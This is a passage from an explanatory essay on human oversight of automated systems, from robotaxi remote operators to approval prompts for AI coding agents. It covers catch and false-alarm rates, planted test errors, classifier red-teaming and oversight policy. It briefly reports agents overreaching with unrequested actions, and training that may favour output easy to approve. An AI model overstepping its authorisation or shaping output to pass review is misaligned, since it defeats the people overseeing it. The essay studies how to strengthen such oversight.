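| Batching related requests in groups of four | 45 min | Less switching | Longer waits, and people may approve a group without reading each request |
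| Ranking requests by risk | 60 min | The most serious requests come first | A bad ranking hides what matters |
| Halving the number of requests | 30 min | Less work and shorter queues | Some harmful actions go ahead unseen |
| Safe behaviour while waiting | 60 min | Delays do less harm | Work still stops |

Batching requests saves time only if they share a context, such as four questions about the same set of invoices. It suits office work better than supervising cars, because a car at an intersection can't wait until three others need help with the same problem.

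Ranking matters a lot when there isn't time for everything, though it doesn't reduce the work. Olsen and Goodrich compare it with showing each robot in turn, like a security system that cycles through its cameras and may miss a fast intruder. A poor ranking can be even worse than cycling. If the system always shows the camera with the most movement, the guard will see only waving trees on a windy night.

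A good ranking must also account for how requests affect one another. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stationary cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. He had no inside information, but he suspected that managing the queue poorly had made the delays worse than understaffing alone would have.

Reducing the number of requests is more effective when many of them are about the same thing. Marking a region as blacked out replaces many separate confirmations with one decision, but a mistake then affects every car in the region. Software can do some of the checking when people supervise AI agents. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) handed review to other agents more than any other supervisory task, sometimes using models from different companies because each missed different problems. They then reviewed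 what remained.

Safe waiting is the most important remedy in a surge, because the other three may not keep the queue short. Smith suggests that a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is less automated than one that keeps moving safely or finds a safe place to stop. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. A rule that applies only when the connection fails would not be enough, since in a backlog the connection works but nobody is free to answer. The car also needs a limit on how long it waits in traffic and the ability to pull over without help.

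An AI agent can usually wait for its supervisor more safely than a car can, and do other work in the meantime. Overloading the supervisor therefore mostly causes delays, as long as the agent doesn't treat a lack of response as approval.

If systems can't wait safely, the company running them has to reduce their number before the queue builds up. In the invented fleet, one request an hour gives a fan-out of 60 / 0.5 + 1 = 121 vehicles per operator. When each vehicle can drive for only five minutes between requests, fan-out falls to 11, so five operators can support 55 vehicles and the company would have to park the other 245.

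## How can one tell whether the supervisor makes a difference?

To tell whether a supervisor prevents harm, an organisation has to measure how well they judge and compare the results with what would have happened without them. Giving them a good screen and a clear job is not enough to show this. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, proposes measures for the organisation, the supervisors, their tools and the AI system. Comparing the system's performance with and without oversight comes closest to answering the question, and most of the other measures help explain the result.

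### What each measure misses

A catch rate means little without the matching false alarm rate. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approval for coding agents, reports that an automated approver called TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of the commands in one set of tests. But it blocked the command that caused the harm in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, and it wrongly blocked 8.8% of the matching harmless tasks. Because the two rates were equal, its decisions did not distinguish harmful from harmless on these tasks.

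A very short decision time can show that nobody read the request, because no one can read a twelve-step log in two seconds. But a long decision time doesn't show good judgment. Hossain and colleagues' participants spent longest on the full log but caught more with the consequence screen. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise. These are reasonable warning signs, but reviewers also get faster with practice. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. A reviewer who knows that managers track review time can leave the prompt open for longer.

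Situation awareness is harder to observe. Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks participants about the situation. The invoice supervisor might have to say which file the agent is preparing, whether it contains more than totals, and what the auditor will receive. Researchers compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. The method only works if the task can be paused, so it suits a simulator or an agent better than a car on a road. It also depends on memory, although a supervisor who doesn't remember the details may still work well by knowing where to look. And someone who understands the situation may still approve a harmful action because of a deadline.

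For workload, researchers often use NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The raw score is the average of the six ratings, usually from 0 to 100. For confidence, Hossain and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 80% sure scores 0.04 if they are right and 0.64 if they are wrong, so lower is better.

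| Screen | Harmful requests refused | Workload | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Full log | 67.5% | 44.3 | 0.164 |
| Organised by consequence | 75.8% | 43.0 | 0.143 |

The ordinary prompt was the least demanding but let the most harm through, so a designer who aimed only for a low workload would have chosen it.

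The Brier scores also need careful interpretation, because they improve when people become more accurate, even if people are no better at knowing which of their decisions are wrong. People were right 68.3% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 80.8% with the consequence screen. If they had stated those percentages as their confidence in every decision, their Brier scores would have been 0.217 and 0.155. Most of the improvement in the table therefore reflects better decisions rather than better knowledge of when to doubt them. Comparing people's confidence in their right and wrong decisions would measure that knowledge more directly.

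Supervisors' reports of feeling in control are an even weaker guide to whether they make a difference. In Yan's experiment, people reported high control under all three permission systems, and their ratings did not differ reliably, although the share of overreach they blocked ranged from 40% to 60%.

### Comparing the supervisor with the alternatives

Even a high catch rate doesn't show that a supervisor adds anything, because a cheaper check might have caught the same errors. In the invented month of 1,000 requests, the supervisor blocked 15 of the 20 harmful ones. Suppose an automated check would have blocked 17, and the supervisor would have caught one of the three it missed.

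| Arrangement | Harmful actions that go ahead | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 20 | 0 |
| Agent and supervisor | 5 | 49 |
| Agent and automated check | 3 | 10 |
| All three, where either can block | 2 | 58 |

The supervisor prevents 15 harmful actions that the agent would have taken alone. If an automated check is already in place, adding the supervisor prevents only one more harmful action and blocks 48 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad that one harmful action would be. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study would have added similarly little to its classifier.

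A supervisor can also undo some of an automated check's protection. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer referred all seven cases of overreach to a person, along with three actions that the task required. If software had blocked all ten, the system would have stopped every case of overreach but completed only 8 of the 11 required actions, or 73%. With people deciding, it completed 96.9% of the required actions but stopped only 53.9% of the overreach. An evaluator who compared this result only with an unsupervised agent would have missed that people allowed overreach that automatic blocking would have stopped.

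Human supervisors need to be compared with a good automated check. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, but the four automated approvers that *Shall We Approve?* lists blocked between 0% and 14.7% of the harmful commands in the tests described above. The two sets of commands differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. But they show that there is no general answer to whether people or software do better, and that an organisation should test its own supervisors and its own automated check on the same cases.

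### What happens when people and AI systems work together

Researchers have often compared an AI system working alone with the same system working with a person, mostly for systems that give advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

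People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is the difference in standard deviations), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI system, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI system outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI system's alone (g = −0.54).

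| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI system. If so, supervisors will add less to accuracy as systems overtake them.

This is a serious warning for oversight, but it isn't conclusive. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input, which is a different job from supervising a system and intervening only occasionally. Average accuracy also usually counts every error equally, so it can fall slightly even when a supervisor prevents the one disastrous error. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: taking over when the system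 fails, catching its errors, and achieving better results together than either could alone. The meta-analysis tests only the third.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study of generative AI, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI divided the work, although this may reflect other differences between the experiments. Checks of only 30 papers at each stage may also have missed errors by the agents.

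Only 171 of the 1,955 results (9%) included a measurement of the AI system alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether adding a person improved on the AI system's performance, which an organisation needs to know before it relies on a supervisor.

### Planting errors to test a supervisor

Harmful actions are rare, and the ones a supervisor misses may go unnoticed. An organisation can still test a supervisor by planting errors it already knows about, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors canaries and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining for the supervisor.

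The test must not cause the harm it simulates, so Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw. A good test also includes unusual but harmless requests, because otherwise a supervisor could pass by refusing everything unusual.

The main difficulty is getting enough data. Suppose that supervisors catch 7 of 50 planted errors, or 14%. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit this result reasonably well:

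(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Errors caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 50 | 14% | 7% to 26% |
| 14 of 100 | 14% | 9% to 22% |
| 70 of 500 | 14% | 11% to 17% |

If supervisors catch 7 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about one in 14 to one in four. Comparing two interfaces is harder. If supervisors catch 7 of 50 errors with the old interface and 14 of 50 with a new one, the improvement could still be due to chance. An evaluator would need about 130 planted errors for each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling from 14% to 28%.

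Planting errors more often gives a result sooner but changes what the test measures. A user who sees 50 prompts a day, with one planted error per 1,000, would need 1,000 working days to see 50 errors. At one per 100, it would take 100 days, but the user would meet errors ten times as often and would probably look harder. Testing 50 people once each avoids this, but it gives an average for the group and almost no information about any one person.

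The same arithmetic limits what a manager can conclude from one miss. A supervisor who catches 75% of errors misses one in four, and misses two in a row about 6% of the time. Retraining such supervisors after every missed canary would mostly penalize them for bad luck. A break is a smaller step, so a manager needs less evidence to offer one.

Planted errors also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Past incidents are a good source of ideas, as long as the supervisors haven't already read about them.

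### Why one experiment found 14% and another 45%

Two experiments in 2026 tested people with ordinary permission prompts and got very different catch rates.

| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the ordinary prompt | 1,053 paid professional testers | 20 unpaid volunteers |
| Main activity | A coding task | Judging requests |
| Harmful requests | One in each session | 6 of 12 |
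| Harmful requests refused | 13.6% | 45.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | Not reported | 8.3% |

The gap is far too large to be chance, and the difference in how hard the requests were to judge would, if anything, have produced the opposite result. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous as displayed, whereas in two thirds of Hossain and colleagues' harmful requests, the violation depended on earlier steps that the ordinary prompt did not show.

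A more likely explanation is what people were doing and expecting. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task, and a dangerous command appeared once among many routine prompts. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests, and half of those requests were harmful, so it made sense to refuse on slight suspicion because a refusal was quite likely to be right.

The entire gap could in principle come from a difference in willingness to refuse, without any difference in skill. The volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests and 8.3% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.26, a measure of their ability to tell the two apart. If they kept that ability but refused only 1% of harmless requests, the standard signal detection model predicts that they would catch about 14% of harmful ones. Nobody can check whether this explains the gap, because Anthropic did not report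 how many harmless requests its testers refused.

Yan's experiment fits the same broad explanation. Participants' only task was again to judge actions. Of the 18 actions, 7 were overreach, and people who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those. They did better than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, perhaps because Yan's plain descriptions made it easier to see that nobody had asked for an action such as buying a lounge pass.

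Experiments in which harmful requests are common are useful for comparing screens because they produce many judgments from few people, but they are a poor guide to how much protection a screen will give at work. Anthropic's design is closer to real working conditions, although its testers had no code of their own to protect. Hossain and colleagues themselves expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

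### Rules that assume people can do the job

If a well-designed test finds that supervisors catch little, the mistake may be the decision to rely on them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions "based solely on automated processing", as the EU's data protection law does. Others require a person to make the final decision. Still others, such as a Washington State law on facial recognition, require "meaningful human review".

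The research Green reviews suggests that people cannot reliably perform the kinds of oversight that these policies require. He argues that the policies also make matters worse by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm by saying that an official will check it, then blame the official when the algorithm does harm.

He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would move the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that oversight fails, to the agency that relies on it. He doesn't conclude that governments should drop human oversight or ban algorithms.

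Green's argument concerns oversight of individual decisions as they are made. It doesn't show that people are equally bad at reviewing a month of results or deciding whether to buy a system. His claim about people's ability is also too general for current interfaces, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 76% of harmful requests with a better screen, up from 45%. But his demand for evidence is sound. An agency that had to report catch rates, false alarm rates and a comparison with the algorithm alone would find it much harder to claim that a person with an "approve" button is a safeguard.

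Public justification also has limits, because an agency may describe oversight that its own targets prevent, as the agency running Robodebt did. Reviewers would therefore need results from actual use as well as a plan.

### People who take the blame

Weak oversight can also harm the supervisor. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame for failures over which they had little control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

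Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

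Newspapers blamed "human error". The president's commission described deeper problems with the plant and its management, but still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators did make the accident worse. Elish objects that this account treats their decision as the cause and leaves out the missing displays, the managers who ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe, and the regulators who neglected valve maintenance.

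The Uber crash that Elish opens with is less clear-cut. The operator could probably have prevented the collision or made it less severe by watching the road, so some of the blame is fair. But the company had created a job in which inattention was likely.

Planted errors could make it fairer to judge someone who approved a harmful request. If most qualified people approve a similar planted request under the same conditions, that person was not unusually careless. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so a company that disciplined a single developer for approving one would be blaming that developer for a common mistake.

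### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they no longer practise. Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at doing the work and at weighing evidence. When the agent produces more than they can read, they start to rely on signs they can check quickly, such as fluent writing or a sensible plan. If developers then count these approvals as successes, training may favour output that is easy to approve, which makes careful review even rarer.

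Each step is plausible, and experiments on feedback support the last one. The evidence that skills decline is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' self-reports and on a brain-scanning study that found reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and a change in brain activity doesn't show that someone has become worse at finding errors.

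It also helps to separate fatigue from loss of skill, which would persist after a rest. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, a decline too fast to be loss of skill. Rest can probably reverse much of this decline, as a day without warnings partly did for the students who installed apps.

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared the examinations they did without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after,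 a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Critics have pointed out that other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed, since the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Even with the AI system, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate without it. Lost skill could explain this only if it outweighed the help from the AI system, so a change in workload or patients seems at least as likely.

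Even if the AI system did cause the decline, the study measured how well doctors work without it. Mitchell and colleagues' claim is about how well people supervise it, which here would mean noticing the growths it misses. The two skills probably overlap a lot but are not the same. The larger body of research doesn't settle the question either, since Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 analysis doesn't establish any effect on skill retention. A direct test would randomly assign people to work with or without an agent for several months, then have both groups check work containing the same planted errors and do some of the work by hand.

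### What organisations can do instead

Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections to their argument. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to read, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. The second is that better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that no display can make up for long sessions or a supervisor's lack of expertise. The third is that well-aligned systems won't need oversight. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that training on tired people's approvals won't produce them.

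Their remedies therefore include changes to the job as well as the interface. They want supervisors to have relevant expertise, no personal benefit from approving, and no targets that reward speed. They also recommend regular work without AI, training in how AI systems fail, enforced breaks, and rotation between tasks. They did not test this set of measures, and some are hard to apply. For example, the invoice user both wants the report and has to check it, so separating the roles would require a second person. An organisation could require one only for payments above a certain size or for files that leave the company.

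An employer can estimate how much protected time supervisors need. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 50 requests a day would take about 14 minutes with the ordinary prompt and 28 with the consequence screen. If an employer introduces the consequence screen without allowing the extra time, supervisors will probably pay no more attention than they would with the ordinary prompt. Time alone isn't enough, as the tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations found when their comments had no visible effect.

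Another reply is to move people's effort from reviewing single actions to testing the automated check. Software doesn't get tired, and testers can plant thousands of errors in the work it checks without alerting it the way repeated tests alert a person. A few specialists who find weaknesses in the check can also protect every user at once. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with simulated attacks and kept some of them secret from Anthropic. The improved classifier caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

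The specialists still need the skill to recognize a harmful action, and they will see fewer real ones if the check works. They also need the authority to delay a release or withdraw a system when the results are bad. Green's proposal would give that authority to an institution instead of a tired reviewer. If tests showed that a supervisor added nothing to the automated check, the agency could no longer count that person as a safeguard. It would have to improve the supervisor's working conditions, find another safeguard or do without the system.
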